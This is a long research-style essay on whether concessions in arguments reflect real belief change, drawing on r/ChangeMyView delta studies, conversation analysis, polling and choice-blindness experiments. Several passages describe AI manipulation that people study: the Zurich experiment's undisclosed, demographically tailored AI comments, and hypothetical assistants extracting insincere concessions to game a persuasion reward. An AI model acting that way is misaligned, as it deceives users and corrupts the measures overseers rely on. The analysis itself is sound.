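Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia (2026), in *Change My View?*, distinguish full reversals, where the poster abandons the original view, from modifications, where the poster revises or qualifies it, and concessions, where the poster admits that a commenter made good points but doesn't fully change their mind. But their data record only whether a comment won a delta, and nobody seems to have counted how many deltas belong in each group. Nabhani, Al-Khatib and colleagues (2025), in *Storytelling in Argumentative Discussions*,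 sort posts by whether the change at stake is in a belief, an attitude, an intention or a behaviour, but this doesn't show how far anyone's view moved.

Many of the deltas that researchers and journalists describe fall well short of a reversal. The Next Web's *Reddit’s r/changemyview is a template for how all online discussion should be* (2019) describes a poster who thought hospitals should force overweight people to lose weight, just as they make anorexic patients gain it. A commenter replied that anorexic patients go to hospital because they are in immediate danger, and most overweight people aren't. The poster awarded a delta and said part of this spoke to "a small part of what I've been thinking". Atkinson and colleagues give the example of a poster who believed most hit artists are bad musicians, and who gave a delta after accepting that pop music serves a purpose and that artists needn't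 write their own songs. Someone could accept both points and still think the artists are bad musicians. *The Diversity of Argument-Making in the Wild* (2022) mentions a delta for a reply suggesting that the poster's terms would be hard to define.

Some deltas seem to reflect a change in the claim being discussed rather than in the poster's view. *Can AI Change Your View?*, a report on an experiment by researchers at the University of Zurich, reproduces a thread in which the poster wanted higher pay for teachers of subjects that schools struggle to staff. A commenter asked why schools shouldn't raise pay for all teachers instead. The poster agreed that all teachers should earn enough to make the jobs competitive, and awarded a delta. But this is compatible with the original view, since a person can want better pay for every teacher and an extra premium for those in hard-to-staff subjects.

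In a radio report for NPR, Malone (2017) describes how Liz Weeks argued that a gift should be judged by its usefulness to the recipient. She held out through 35 pages of replies, until someone granted her premise but pointed out that cash isn't always the most useful gift, because people don't always know what's best to buy themselves. Weeks called this a very good point and awarded a delta. This was a real update if she had believed that cash is always best, but if she had only thought it usually is, she could have agreed at the start.

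These examples can't show how common partial changes are, because the people who chose them wanted illustrations. For a proper count, a researcher could sort the explanations that posters wrote with their deltas into reversals, modifications and concessions. Atkinson and colleagues collected about 36,000 of these explanations, averaging about 80 words each. Many would probably be hard to classify, because about 60% of the words in the explanations already appeared in the post or the winning comment, and a poster can repeat a commenter's point out of either conviction or politeness.

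The forum asks for deltas even for partial changes, so neither a delta nor a concession proves that the poster gave up the original view. Yet *LiFT* (2026) instructs a language model to label whether a poster's view changed, and to count "concessions, acknowledgments, or explicit reconsideration" as evidence that it did. A model following these instructions might well record a change of view when a poster writes, "Good point, but I still want the ban."

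The apparent success rate also depends on what one counts. Dayter and Messerli found that 61,904 of about 6.1 million comments, or 1%, won a delta between 2013 and 2020. In the social and political threads studied in *The language of opinion change on social media* (2022), 38,165 comments won deltas from the original poster, and another 504,550 got a reply from the poster but no delta. Posters therefore gave deltas to about 7% of the comments they answered. Yet in a similar set of threads, about 47% of posts led to at least one delta, because each post attracts dozens of comments. A developer who scored whole discussions instead of single messages would therefore conclude that people change their minds far more often.

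The argument usually continues after a delta. *Emergent Influence Networks in Good-Faith Online Discussions* (2023) reports that threads with a change of opinion had an average of 58 replies before a delta and 34 after it. The later replies are consistent with much of the original view remaining, though commenters also argue among themselves.

### Which comments win deltas?

Freeborn and colleagues studied 3,051 posts and about 293,000 comments. They used a language model to label replies for ten strategies, then a statistical model to relate those strategies to whether the poster awarded a delta. The results for seven of the strategies are below. A positive coefficient means the strategy was associated with higher odds of a delta.

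| What the commenter does | Coefficient | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Concedes points or offers a compromise | +0.86 | < 0.001 |
| Shows empathy and builds rapport | +0.39 | < 0.001 |
| Sets limits or exceptions | −0.10 | 0.519 |
| Reframes the issue or redefines terms | −0.11 | 0.086 |
| Uses logic and evidence | −0.16 | 0.029 |
| Challenges assumptions and arguments | −0.37 | < 0.001 |
| Deflects or changes the subject | −0.48 | < 0.001 |

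The concessions in the first row come from the commenter, not the poster. Taken at face value, +0.86 multiplies the odds of a delta by about 2.4. But the statistical model also includes a language model's forecast of whether the poster would change their mind, and lets each strategy's effect vary with it. Unless Freeborn and colleagues centred the forecasts, which they don't mention doing, +0.86 applies only where the forecast was zero, and the effect could be larger or smaller at other forecasts.

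Of the moves most like swapping a claim, reframing and setting exceptions made no significant difference, and changing the subject was associated with fewer deltas. These results are mildly reassuring about people who can answer back in public, but they don't show what an assistant could achieve after thousands of rounds of training.

All these figures are associations, because commenters chose their own strategies. Commenters who already share much of a poster's outlook can concede more points, and they may be more persuasive for other reasons. *Persuasion in Online Conversations Is Associated with Alignment in Expressed Human Values* (2026) found that delta-winning comments tended to come from people whose values were already closer to the poster's. Stubborn posters may also provoke blunter challenges, which would make blunt challenges look less effective than they are.

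Conceding may also win deltas because it leaves less to argue about. A commenter who grants most of a view and disputes one detail, as in the cash example, needs the poster to give up little, and a change on a detail earns the same delta as a reversal. The result for setting exceptions counts somewhat against this explanation, since exceptions are also small requests. Data that separated posters' reversals from their concessions on details would help settle the matter.

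Musi and colleagues found no such advantage for conceding. They compared winning and losing comments on similar topics in the same threads, and found that agreeing with a point and then objecting to it, usually with "but", was almost equally common in both. Freeborn and colleagues used a broader category that also includes compromises and common ground, so both results may be right. Still, the disagreement is a reason not to claim that conceding a point doubles a commenter's chances of changing someone's view.

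Martínez Peguero and Watanabe's *Change My Frame* (2024) provides less evidence about reframing than its title might suggest. They gathered 32,306 posts, each paired with a direct reply that won a delta, and treated the replies as examples of reframing. The data include no replies that failed to win a delta, so they can't show whether reframing wins deltas. Models trained on the pairs also did poorly at producing reframings, and Martínez Peguero and Watanabe suspect this is because the comments contain too much other material. They define a reframed sentence as one that changes the emphasis while remaining compatible with the original. That definition is awkward here, because if every winning comment were a reframing, no poster would have had to give up their view to accept one.

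### Do deltas mean anything outside the thread?

Some evidence suggests that posters give deltas in response to the content of an argument. Chen and colleagues compared winning and losing replies and found that posters were more likely to give deltas to longer replies, replies with links, and replies whose vocabulary differed more from the original post's. This is consistent with posters often giving deltas for new information, although they may also be rewarding the effort behind a long reply full of links.

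People's behavior after awarding a delta would be better evidence. *On the Relation between Opinion Change and Information Consumption on Reddit* (Petruzzellis, Bonchi and colleagues, 2023) compared 13,871 people who had awarded a delta on a social or political topic with 15,026 who had posted without awarding one. The study examined each person's comments in 51 other Reddit communities for a year before and a year after the post. A person "left" a community if they commented there only before the post, and "joined" if they commented there only after it.

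Overall, people who had awarded a delta were no more likely to join or leave communities than those who hadn't. But they were significantly more likely to do so in seven communities, most of them devoted to political satire and memes. One was The_Donald, a forum for Donald Trump's supporters, which delta-givers were roughly 20% more likely to leave. That result is harder to interpret because Reddit restricted and eventually banned the forum.

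Petruzzellis and colleagues then measured how much each community used "dramatic language", the vocabulary typical of propaganda, hoaxes and satire. The more a community used it, the more likely delta-givers were than other posters to leave that community (r = 0.46), and also to join it (r = 0.39). These correlations describe differences between the 51 communities, not between individual people. Communities that gained people also tended to lose them, so the figures don't show whether anyone moved towards their new opinion.

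The topic of a post helped to predict which communities a delta-giver would join or leave, almost as well as the person's past activity did. But Petruzzellis and colleagues tested this only on people who had awarded deltas, and someone who posts about gun control may start reading about guns whether or not a commenter persuades them. Posting on r/ChangeMyView at all was more strongly linked to changing communities than awarding a delta was. Its posters had about 50% higher odds of changing communities than similar users of a general question-and-answer forum. The study is observational, as Petruzzellis and colleagues acknowledge, and it only weakly supports the idea that a delta marks a lasting change.

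### AI accounts competing for deltas

The Zurich researchers used deltas to measure how persuasive AI comments were. From November 2024 to March 2025, they used accounts on the forum to post comments written by language models, without telling users at the time. For each post, the system drafted 16 replies and another model picked the best. For some accounts, the system tailored replies to the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which a model had guessed from the poster's history.

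| Source of the comments | Share that won a delta |
|---|---|
| AI, tailored to the poster | 18% |
| AI, using only the post | 17% |
| AI, trained on past delta-winning comments | 9% |
| People replying directly to posts | 3% |

The human figure includes every hurried reply and clarifying question, so it is easy for the best of 16 drafts to beat. *Can AI Change Your View?* also compares the accounts with individual users, and finds that the tailored comments did better than about 98% of people with a strong record of winning deltas. The accounts had commented on 1,061 posts, but the analysis covers only 478 because the researchers excluded posts that were later deleted. Those deletions could have biased the result in either direction.

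The experiment shows that AI comments can win deltas at a high rate, but not that they change minds at that rate. The researchers didn't ask posters how confident they were before and after reading a comment, so the 18% could be any mix of reversals, small concessions and courtesies. Training a model on past winning comments didn't help, since its comments won about half as many deltas as the other AI comments. But that model learned to imitate successful comments and was never rewarded for winning deltas itself.

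When the forum's moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025, many users objected that they had never consented to it, and the researchers decided not to publish the results.

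## Why do people concede without being convinced?

In Plato's *Gorgias*, an ambitious Athenian named Callicles repeatedly agrees to things he doesn't believe. The dialogue is fiction, but unlike most chat logs, it includes his own explanations of why he agrees. Callicles maintains that pleasure and goodness are the same thing. Socrates questions him in small steps, and Callicles soon complains that the questions are petty. Gorgias, a famous orator staying with Callicles, asks him to keep answering for the listeners' sake, and he does.

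Callicles grants one point after another, until Socrates draws the absurd conclusion that bad people are at least as good as good ones. Callicles replies that he has been watching the "puerile delight with which you cling to any concession", even a joking one. Socrates begs him not to give answers he doesn't believe. Callicles then agrees with him about flattery "in order that your argument may reach a conclusion", and to please Gorgias. Later he says he doesn't care about any of it and "only gave you those answers to oblige Gorgias".

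In Plato's *Gorgias*, Socrates wins many admissions from Callicles but hardly changes his views. When Socrates says that aiming only at people's pleasure is ignoble flattery, Callicles replies, "Be it so, if you like." Yet when Socrates later asks for his frank view of which kind of politics to practice, he chooses serving the citizens' wants. Callicles also says he was joking when he conceded some points, but he says this only after Socrates has cornered him. He may be saving face, and a person who disowns a concession may have meant it at the time.

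In Plato's *Gorgias*, Callicles tells Socrates that his argument seems right, though he can't say how, but "I do not quite believe you." He can't find the flaw in the argument and still doesn't accept its conclusion. A chatbot user who writes "I can't answer that" may be in the same position. This can be reasonable, because a fluent opponent can produce bad arguments faster than most people can find what is wrong with them.

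### Politeness, fatigue and the wish to leave

Callicles concedes because he wants to please Gorgias, is tired of the questions, and wants the argument to end. These motives are distinct, though they often occur together. A polite person agrees to avoid contradicting someone, a tired person agrees because thinking of an objection takes too much effort, and a person who wants to leave agrees because it is the quickest way to get to something else. In the four-part score, all three motives affect e₁, the difference between what the user says and what they believe.

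| Motive | What it might look like in a log | What should make it less common |
|---|---|---|
| Politeness | Praise followed by the original view: "That's a really good point, though I'd still want a ban" | Making it clear that nobody will mind a "no" |
| Fatigue | Replies shrink to "sure" and "I guess", and the user stops correcting mistakes | Asking earlier, or after a break |
| Wish to leave | A sudden, complete concession with a request attached: "OK, you're right. Can you finish my letter now?" | Letting the user change the subject without answering |

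The signs in the middle column are plausible guesses, and none is conclusive. People who have really changed their minds also say "good point", get tired and have letters to finish. The last column gives a better test. If a developer let a random half of users skip the question and far fewer of them conceded, some users in the other half probably conceded because they wanted to leave. However, some convinced users would skip the question too.

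A user can leave an argument with a chatbot by closing the window, but they may concede instead because they still need something from it. Suppose our user, who gives the under-16s ban a credence of 0.80, wants help with a letter to their MP supporting it, and the assistant keeps raising objections. A short concession such as "Fine, maybe a ban goes too far" may get the letter written. Callicles was in a similar position, since he couldn't walk out without offending his guest. We should therefore expect more of these concessions when the assistant controls something the user wants, as it does in most of its ordinary work.

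### The preference for agreement

Even people who are neither tired nor in a hurry find it easier to agree. *Conversation Analysis* (Goodwin and Heritage, 1990) reviews research by Harvey Sacks, Anita Pomerantz and others on "preference", which in this field means how talk is organised, regardless of what the speakers privately want. People usually agree promptly and emphatically. They tend to delay and soften disagreement, beginning with a silence, a "well" or even a "yes, but". Turning down an invitation as quickly as people normally accept one seems rude.

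Pomerantz pointed out that a delay before a disagreement gives the first speaker a chance to revise what they said. *On the Preferences for Agreement and Contiguity in Sequences in Conversation* (Sacks, 1987) includes an example in which one person asks whether a place has a good cook. After a pause, the same person adds, "Nothing special?" The other says no and explains that everybody takes turns. The reply is a disagreement with the first question but an agreement with the second. In this case the agreement is also accurate, because the person asking noticed the pause and changed the question to fit. An assistant that wanted a concession could instead respond to hesitation by pressing harder.

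A written log usually doesn't show the pause. It may still contain the "yes, but", though a judge who reads too quickly may miss the "but". Refusals can be harder to spot. Goodwin and Heritage note that people tend to give "no fault" reasons for refusing, saying they can't rather than that they don't want to. Similarly, "You probably know more about this than I do" could be a polite way of declining to agree, though it reads like giving in.

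Sometimes the polite response is to disagree, as when a friend says they are hopeless at cooking. An assistant could exploit this by saying, "I'm probably explaining this badly." Many users would reply, "No, it makes sense," and a careless judge might take that as acceptance of the argument. Goodwin and Heritage describe these patterns as well established in American and British English, so a judge that learned them from speakers of those varieties might misread people elsewhere.

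### Compliance and internalisation

Kelman distinguished compliance, in which people outwardly go along with someone to gain approval or avoid punishment, from internalisation, in which they accept a view because it fits what they already believe and value. In an experiment published in 1958, he tried to produce each one separately. Black first-year students at an American college took part in 1954, shortly before the Supreme Court ruled against segregated public schools. They heard a recorded speaker argue that some private Black colleges should stay all-Black even if segregation ended.

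In one experiment, some students heard that a speaker controlled money their college depended on and might withdraw it if they disagreed with him. Others heard that he was a leading expert. All of them filled in a signed questionnaire that they thought the speaker would see, then two anonymous ones, the second a week or two later. Students agreed with the powerful speaker more when they had to sign, while agreement with the expert was about the same each time. Compliance therefore depended on whether students thought the speaker would see their answers. A user who tells an assistant that it has changed their mind is in much the same position as a student signing the first questionnaire, which is one reason to use a separate questioner.

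False confessions are the extreme case. In 1985 the psychologists Saul Kassin and Lawrence Wrightsman used Kelman's distinction to separate suspects who confess under pressure while knowing they are innocent from those who come to believe they are guilty. The Central Park jogger case is a well-known example of the first kind, compliance. In 1989 five teenagers told police they had taken part in an attack on a woman in New York. They soon retracted their confessions and said they had expected to go home if they confessed. A court cleared them in 2002, after another man confessed and his DNA matched the evidence.

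Peter Reilly seems to have internalised his 1973 confession, at least for a time. He was 18 and had found his mother dying at their Connecticut home. Police told him that he had failed a lie-detector test, and over many hours of questioning he began to doubt his memory and concluded that he must have killed her. A judge later overturned his conviction. In the report's terms, the teenagers' confessions were insincere expression, while Reilly's credence did move, though towards something false. Chatbots can't hold people in custody, so we can't infer from these cases how often users give in. But the cases show that people sometimes make a very damaging admission to end a conversation, and a user risks almost nothing by conceding a point about social media.

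### When pollsters argue back

Pollsters sometimes ask people for their opinion, give them an argument against it and then ask whether they still hold it. In March 2017, for example, pollsters for the Kaiser Family Foundation asked Americans whether all private health plans should have to cover maternity care. They then asked supporters what they would think if they heard that some people would have to pay for benefits they don't use, and 28% dropped their support. Opponents heard that without the rule, maternity cover could become unaffordable for people who need it, and 43% stopped opposing the rule.

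A meta-analysis of 287 such counterarguments, from American surveys between 1973 and 2018, found that an average of 38% of people changed their first answer. The figure ranged from 2% to 86% depending on the question. It averaged 50% for government budgets and spending, and 35% for pensions and retirement. People who were initially in favour of something were more likely to switch than people who were against it.

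People also switched more if the pollster had already challenged them. In the 111 cases where the survey had asked how strongly people held their first view, each earlier counterargument was associated with about 2.7 percentage points more switching, or about 8 points after three. Repeated questioning could be wearing people down, but this could also be ordinary persuasion, since someone who has heard four reasons to doubt a policy has more grounds for doubt than someone who has heard one. The pollsters might also have tended to save their best arguments for last.

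Two other results offer weak evidence about people's motives. People switched less when the first question came near the start of a survey. Those asked later may have been more tired, although the meta-analysis suggests they may have been more engaged. In the same 111 cases, switching was also about 14 points higher online, where there was no interviewer. We would expect the opposite if people mainly switched out of politeness to an interviewer. Online respondents may have answered more carelessly, or felt less embarrassed about contradicting themselves. If they felt less embarrassed, then embarrassment can discourage concessions as well as encourage them.

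The 38% does not measure how many people give in to pressure. The counterarguments contained information that was partly new to the people who heard it, so some of them may have had good reason to change their answers. Many of the questions also began with "what if you heard" or "what if you knew". A hypothetical consequence, such as the casualties in Pew's question about Iraq, can change a person's answer without changing what they think of the original policy.

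The meta-analysis also counted "don't know" and refusals to answer as switching, so the 38% includes people who became unsure and people who just wanted to stop answering. Nobody asked the same people again a week later. There was also no comparison group that answered the first question twice without hearing an argument, and some people in such a group would probably have changed their answers anyway. The figure is still a useful warning, because an assistant that gets 38% of users to back away from a policy view after one objection has done no better than the average poll question.

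### Are people polite to computers?

Politeness may affect how people answer chatbots if they treat them as social partners. People give kinder feedback to the person it concerns than to a third party, and Nass, Moon and Carney (1999) tested whether the same is true with computers in *Are people polite to computers?* A computer taught students some facts about American culture, tested them and praised its own teaching. Some students then rated its performance on the same computer, and others on an identical one in another room. Those who used the same computer gave higher ratings, averaging 5.6 out of 10 compared with 4.5.

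The original groups had only ten people each. In *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, Heyselaar (2023) repeated the experiment with 132 people, following the original scripts closely, and both groups gave an average rating of 5.7. Heyselaar suggests that people respond socially to technology only while it is new. But participants may have assumed that the two computers were connected and been polite to both. The ratings are compatible with this explanation, since both averages were close to the higher figure in the original study, though comparing students' ratings across countries and decades is risky.

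Chatbots may differ from the computers in these experiments, which avoided even the word "I", because chatbots hold a conversation. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* predicts, but does not show, that people will apply social rules to chatbots because the technology is still emerging and gives stronger social cues. More than a billion people now use AI, so chatbots may not seem new for much longer.

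Real conversations provide some indirect evidence. *Exploring Human-LLM Conversations* (2024) found that users often said "please" and "thank you" to chatbots. They seldom began with thanks but gave them more often as the conversation went on, typically in their last message. The study suggests that people first treat chatbots like search engines and gradually adopt the manners they use with other people. If so, politeness might be strongest near the end of a conversation, when a belief-revision reward would record the user's final position.

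People still seem to make less effort for machines than for each other. Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) found that people did more to engage or appease an interviewer they thought was human than one they thought was a computer. *One size fits all* reports that people were less considerate towards robots than towards humans, even after the researchers adapted the task to suit robots. So people are probably somewhat polite to chatbots, but less so than to other people. None of these studies measured whether users overstate their agreement with a chatbot to be nice to it.

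### Doing what the questioner wants

People may also change their answers because they have worked out what the questioner hopes to hear, which is called a demand effect. The psychiatrist Martin Orne drew attention to the problem in 1962. While looking for a task so pointless that people would refuse to continue, he gave participants about 2,000 sheets of additions to do. The experimenter gave up after five and a half hours, before the participants did. Orne then told people to tear each completed sheet into at least 32 pieces and start the next. They carried on for hours, apparently because they assumed the experiment had some purpose.

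More recent evidence suggests that demand effects in surveys are often small. In *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, Mummolo and Peterson (2019) repeated five political science experiments online with more than 12,000 people. Telling randomly chosen participants what the researchers expected to find didn't change the results. Even paying people to give answers that fitted the hypothesis didn't consistently change them.

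In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) encouraged participants to give the answers the researchers wanted. In 11 standard tasks, such as deciding how much money to share with a stranger, they told some participants that the researchers expected high answers and others that the researchers expected low ones. The two groups' answers differed by an average of only 0.13 standard deviations. When the researchers said that participants would be doing them a favour by answering higher or lower, the average difference was about 0.6. On a 0–100 belief scale with a standard deviation of 25, these differences would be about 3 and 15 points.

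People can probably tell which answer is wanted more easily in a long conversation with a persuasive assistant than in a survey experiment. Survey participants usually see only one version of a question, so even those who want to help have trouble knowing how. A user who has just spent ten minutes hearing objections to a ban knows which way the assistant is pushing them and remembers where they started. If they don't move, the assistant can ask again. Training also selects for wording that gets concessions, so a demand effect (people giving the answer they think is wanted) that is small on average could become large if some phrases produce much more of it than others.

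Orne's participants, however, wanted to contribute to science, and many chatbot users feel no such loyalty to a company's product. Some may enjoy refusing to agree with it. The survey results are a good reason not to assume that every change of mind in an AI experiment is a demand effect, especially if someone other than the assistant asks the final question. They are much weaker evidence against demand effects when the score is based on what users tell the assistant that is trying to persuade them.

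### Users who refuse to give way

Some people feel no need to be polite. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published a study in which a chatbot tried to talk people out of conspiracy theories they believed. Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) read the transcripts, focusing on how participants resisted, and discuss them in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*. Among participants who said they hadn't been convinced, some mildly reported that their view was the same, while others were furious. One wrote, "I'm sick of talking to a pile of wires and electrical impulses", and told the chatbot to take a hike.

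Other users objected to what they saw as the chatbot's character. One told it, "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows but the world is much darker." Another thought it accepted anything in writing as true. Wardle and colleagues point out that researchers usually expect people to trust a machine more if it seems human, but these users attributed human faults to the chatbot, such as gullibility, and used those faults as reasons to dismiss what it said.

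These messages show that a person can be tired of a conversation and still refuse to concede. The study's design may have made refusing easier, because each conversation had a set number of rounds and agreeing didn't end it sooner. The quotations come from people who said they were unconvinced, so they can't show how many others gave in to be polite. Arguing with the chatbot may also have made some of the angry users more certain of their theories, as Wardle and colleagues warn.

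## Can a mistaken or insincere concession become a real belief?

Callicles kept his opinions after conceding, and many people who agree out of politeness probably do the same. But saying something can also change what the speaker believes. Suppose our user, who gives the under-16s ban a credence of 0.80, says "maybe 40%" just to end the argument. In the four-part score, the whole drop of 0.40 is insincere expression (e₁). If having said this leads the user to candidly answer 0.70 a week later, e₁ is zero and their belief has changed by −0.10.

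### Three accounts

Psychologists have three main explanations of how this could happen. One is cognitive dissonance, which Leon Festinger proposed in 1957. He argued that people feel uncomfortable when their thoughts conflict, such as "I support a ban" and "I've just said I'm against it", and that they can relieve the discomfort by changing their opinion. In later versions of the theory, people have less need to change their opinion if they have a good excuse for what they said, such as having had no choice.

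Daryl Bem's self-perception theory, from the 1960s, holds that people often work out their own attitudes by observing what they say and do, much as they would work out someone else's. A user who remembers speaking against a ban may conclude that they must have doubts about it, even if speaking against it caused them no discomfort.

Tory Higgins and William Rholes reported the "saying is believing" effect in 1978. Students described a person to a listener who supposedly liked or disliked him, and they slanted the description to suit the listener. They later remembered the person in line with that slant. A related idea is self-persuasion, in which people convince themselves by thinking up arguments.

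The accounts disagree about which concessions should change a person's beliefs. If a user knows they agreed only to get a letter finished, dissonance and self-perception both predict little change, because the user has an outside reason for agreeing. Self-perception predicts a larger change when a user wrongly accepts the assistant's summary of their view, because they think they held that view all along and see no outside reason for agreeing. Self-persuasion could affect either user if they think of arguments for what they said.

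### Arguing against your own opinion

The usual test of dissonance is the induced-compliance experiment, in which researchers get people to argue for something they oppose. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, ran it in 39 laboratories in 19 countries, with 4,898 participants. They told students that their university was considering an unpopular policy, usually a large rise in tuition fees, and that a committee wanted arguments in favour. They reminded some students that they were free to refuse, but told others to write. A third group, also free to refuse, suggested other policies to the committee. Most laboratories had asked for the students' opinions at least a week earlier, and all asked straight after the writing.

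| What the students wrote | How free they felt to refuse (1–9) | Change in support for the policy (1–9 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments for the policy, free to refuse | 6.50 | +1.00 |
| Arguments for the policy, told to write | 4.44 | +0.97 |
| Suggestions about other policies, free to refuse | 6.91 | +0.47 |

Freedom to refuse should have made the change larger, but it made practically no difference. The project was based on a 1983 experiment with ten people in each group, in which the students who were free to refuse differed from the others by about 2.4 standard deviations.

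Critics replied that the students told to write still felt fairly free, so they may have felt dissonance too. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), in *When Replication Fails*, answer that nine earlier studies reported the effect even though their low-choice groups felt even freer. They also list over a hundred earlier experiments, none with more than 70 people per group. The replication can't refute dissonance theory as a whole, but it leaves little reason to trust the classic result about choice.

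Writing the arguments raised students' support for the policy by about half a point more than writing about other policies did. Their average support rose from about 1.6 to 2.6 on a scale where 9 is strong agreement, so they were still far from agreeing with it on average. Support also rose by 0.47 in the third group, so some of the movement had nothing to do with arguing for the policy. People who start near the bottom of a scale have little room to move down, so any change in their answers is likely to be an increase.

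It is less clear why writing the arguments mattered. Students who argued for the policy felt more conflicted than the others, as dissonance theory predicts. But among those who were free to refuse, the more conflicted students ended up less favourable to the policy, which is some evidence against the idea that discomfort drives the change. However, students who hated the policy most may have felt worst about defending it. Vaidis and colleagues think the discomfort is evidence against self-perception, but discomfort can accompany a change without causing it. Self-persuasion fits the results at least as well, since the two groups whose attitudes changed most had both spent several minutes thinking of reasons.

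If that is right, a bare "fine, you're right" should change a user's beliefs less than a concession they have to explain. An assistant that responds to a polite concession with "What changed your mind?" is asking for a short essay of this kind. r/ChangeMyView may be doing the same when it asks posters to explain their deltas.

### Choice blindness

The students knew they were arguing for somebody else's position, but people in choice blindness experiments defend an answer they never gave because they haven't noticed that their answer was switched. In the first study, from 2005, people chose the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenter sometimes showed them the other face as their choice. Many didn't notice, and explained why they had preferred the face they were shown.

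Hall, Johansson and Strandberg extended this to moral opinions in *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012). They asked 160 people walking through a park to rate 12 statements from 1 to 9. One was that governments ought to be forbidden from monitoring email on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism. When participants turned back to the first page, a lightly glued slip of paper had come off, leaving two of the statements reversed, with "permitted" in place of "forbidden". The experimenter then summed up the supposed answer ("So you do agree that…?") and asked for reasons.

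Participants caught slightly under half of the reversals, even counting those who said only afterwards that something had felt wrong. Sixty-nine percent missed at least one. Three raters who didn't know the original answers read transcripts of the explanations and judged that 53% of participants had argued unequivocally against their own earlier view at least once. Strong opinions protected participants only partly, since they missed 31% of reversals even when their original answer was at the very end of the scale. Politeness probably doesn't explain much of this, because the experimenters had said they wouldn't judge anyone's views, and correcting a slip on a form is easy. The experimenters revealed the trick straight away, so they couldn't see whether the new opinions would last.

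In a second experiment, reported in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (2013), Hall, Strandberg and colleagues surveyed people shortly before Sweden's 2010 election on 12 issues that divided the left-wing and right-wing coalitions. For 113 participants, the experimenter secretly filled in a second form favouring the other side and stuck it over the first. These participants corrected only 22% of the altered answers they had to explain, and 92% accepted a total that put them in the wrong camp. Their voting intentions then moved by an average of 15.9 points out of 100 towards that camp, compared with 1.7 points in a group with unaltered answers.

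The study's headline figure is that 48% of participants were willing to consider changing sides, but this includes 12% who were undecided both before and after. Only 10% went from firmly supporting one coalition to firmly supporting the other, and the experimenter measured this within minutes. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017) reports a similar experiment in Argentina, where people again accepted altered answers but their voting intentions didn't change. They were also less confident about the altered answers, even when they hadn't noticed the alteration.

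### Do the changes last?

The best evidence on this comes from *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018). The researchers had 140 people at a Swedish university rate 12 policy statements on a tablet, on a scale from 0 to 100. The tablet then showed them four of their answers, two of which it had moved to the opposite side of the scale. Half the participants only had to read out the displayed answers, and the other half also had to explain them. Everyone rated the same statements on paper a few minutes later and again after about a week. The researchers then repeated the experiment with 232 people.

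Participants accepted 52% of the altered answers in the first experiment and 50% in the second. The table gives the share of later answers on the opposite side of the scale from the person's original answer.

| What happened to the original answer | Minutes later (first / second experiment) | A week later (first / second experiment) |
|---|---|---|
| Altered, and the person accepted it | 73% / 67% | 41% / 47% |
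| Altered, and the person corrected it | 10% / 6% | 10% / 8% |
| Left alone | 11% / 13% | 12% / 17% |

People who accept a false answer tend to have been less confident in the original one, so the first row partly reflects opinions that were easy to move. It is fairer to compare all the altered answers, including the corrected ones, with the unaltered ones, because the tablet randomly selected which to alter. On that comparison, showing people a false answer once had a modest effect, moving opinions by 12 or 13 points within minutes, and by about 5 points in the first experiment and 7 in the second after a week.

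Having to explain the false answer seemed to strengthen the effect. Among people who accepted it, those who had given reasons were about 20 points from their original view a week later, compared with about 10 points for those who had only read it out. This is consistent with self-persuasion, but the evidence for it is limited. Explaining also made people somewhat more likely to notice that their answer had been altered, so the two groups of accepters may have differed to begin with. Across all the altered answers, explaining made no significant difference. In the second experiment, people who accepted a false answer did not shift further if they had talked about it for longer, although people who corrected one did shift further towards it the longer they had spent on it.

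Some changes of this kind don't last. In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) secretly swapped people's choices and found that people came to like the swapped-in options more, but Strandberg and colleagues report that the effect was gone a week later. Changed opinions on policy may have lasted longer because people had arguments to remember, though nobody seems to have tested this directly.

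Strandberg and colleagues favour a version of self-perception as the explanation. In their account, a participant filling in the second survey remembers both their original answer and the false one the tablet displayed, and reconciles them by choosing an answer somewhere in between.

If an assistant's misstatement of a user's starting view, such as "So you're certain that a ban is the answer", works like the altered tablet, a user at 0.80 who accepts the word "certain" may drift towards 0.95. If they later said 0.85, the score would show a softening even though their real credence had risen from 0.80. This is a guess, because the experiments moved answers to the opposite side of the scale rather than exaggerating them on the same side.

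### When AI supplies the words

AI writing tools offer people sentences to adopt as their own. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with help from a model set to argue one side, and its help affected both their posts and their answers to a survey afterwards.

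*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, by Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues, reports two more experiments, with a combined 2,582 participants, on questions such as whether the death penalty should be illegal. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a person typed "In my view" and the assistant offered to finish the sentence with the claim that the death penalty violates the Eighth Amendment's ban on cruel and unusual punishment. On a five-point scale, people who had the biased assistant ended up almost half a point closer to its position than people who didn't. A disclaimer that the AI could make mistakes didn't prevent the effect. About three-quarters of those who had AI help called its suggestions reasonable and balanced.

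The shift also appeared among people who accepted none of the suggestions. They can't have inferred their views from words they never used, so self-perception doesn't fully explain the shift. The suggestion about the Eighth Amendment contains an argument, which might itself persuade a reader. *Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests another explanation. Its participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the assistant had chosen which ideas they considered. The study wasn't designed to establish cause and effect, but a series of leading questions could work in the same way, since a user can answer each one candidly and never consider the other side.

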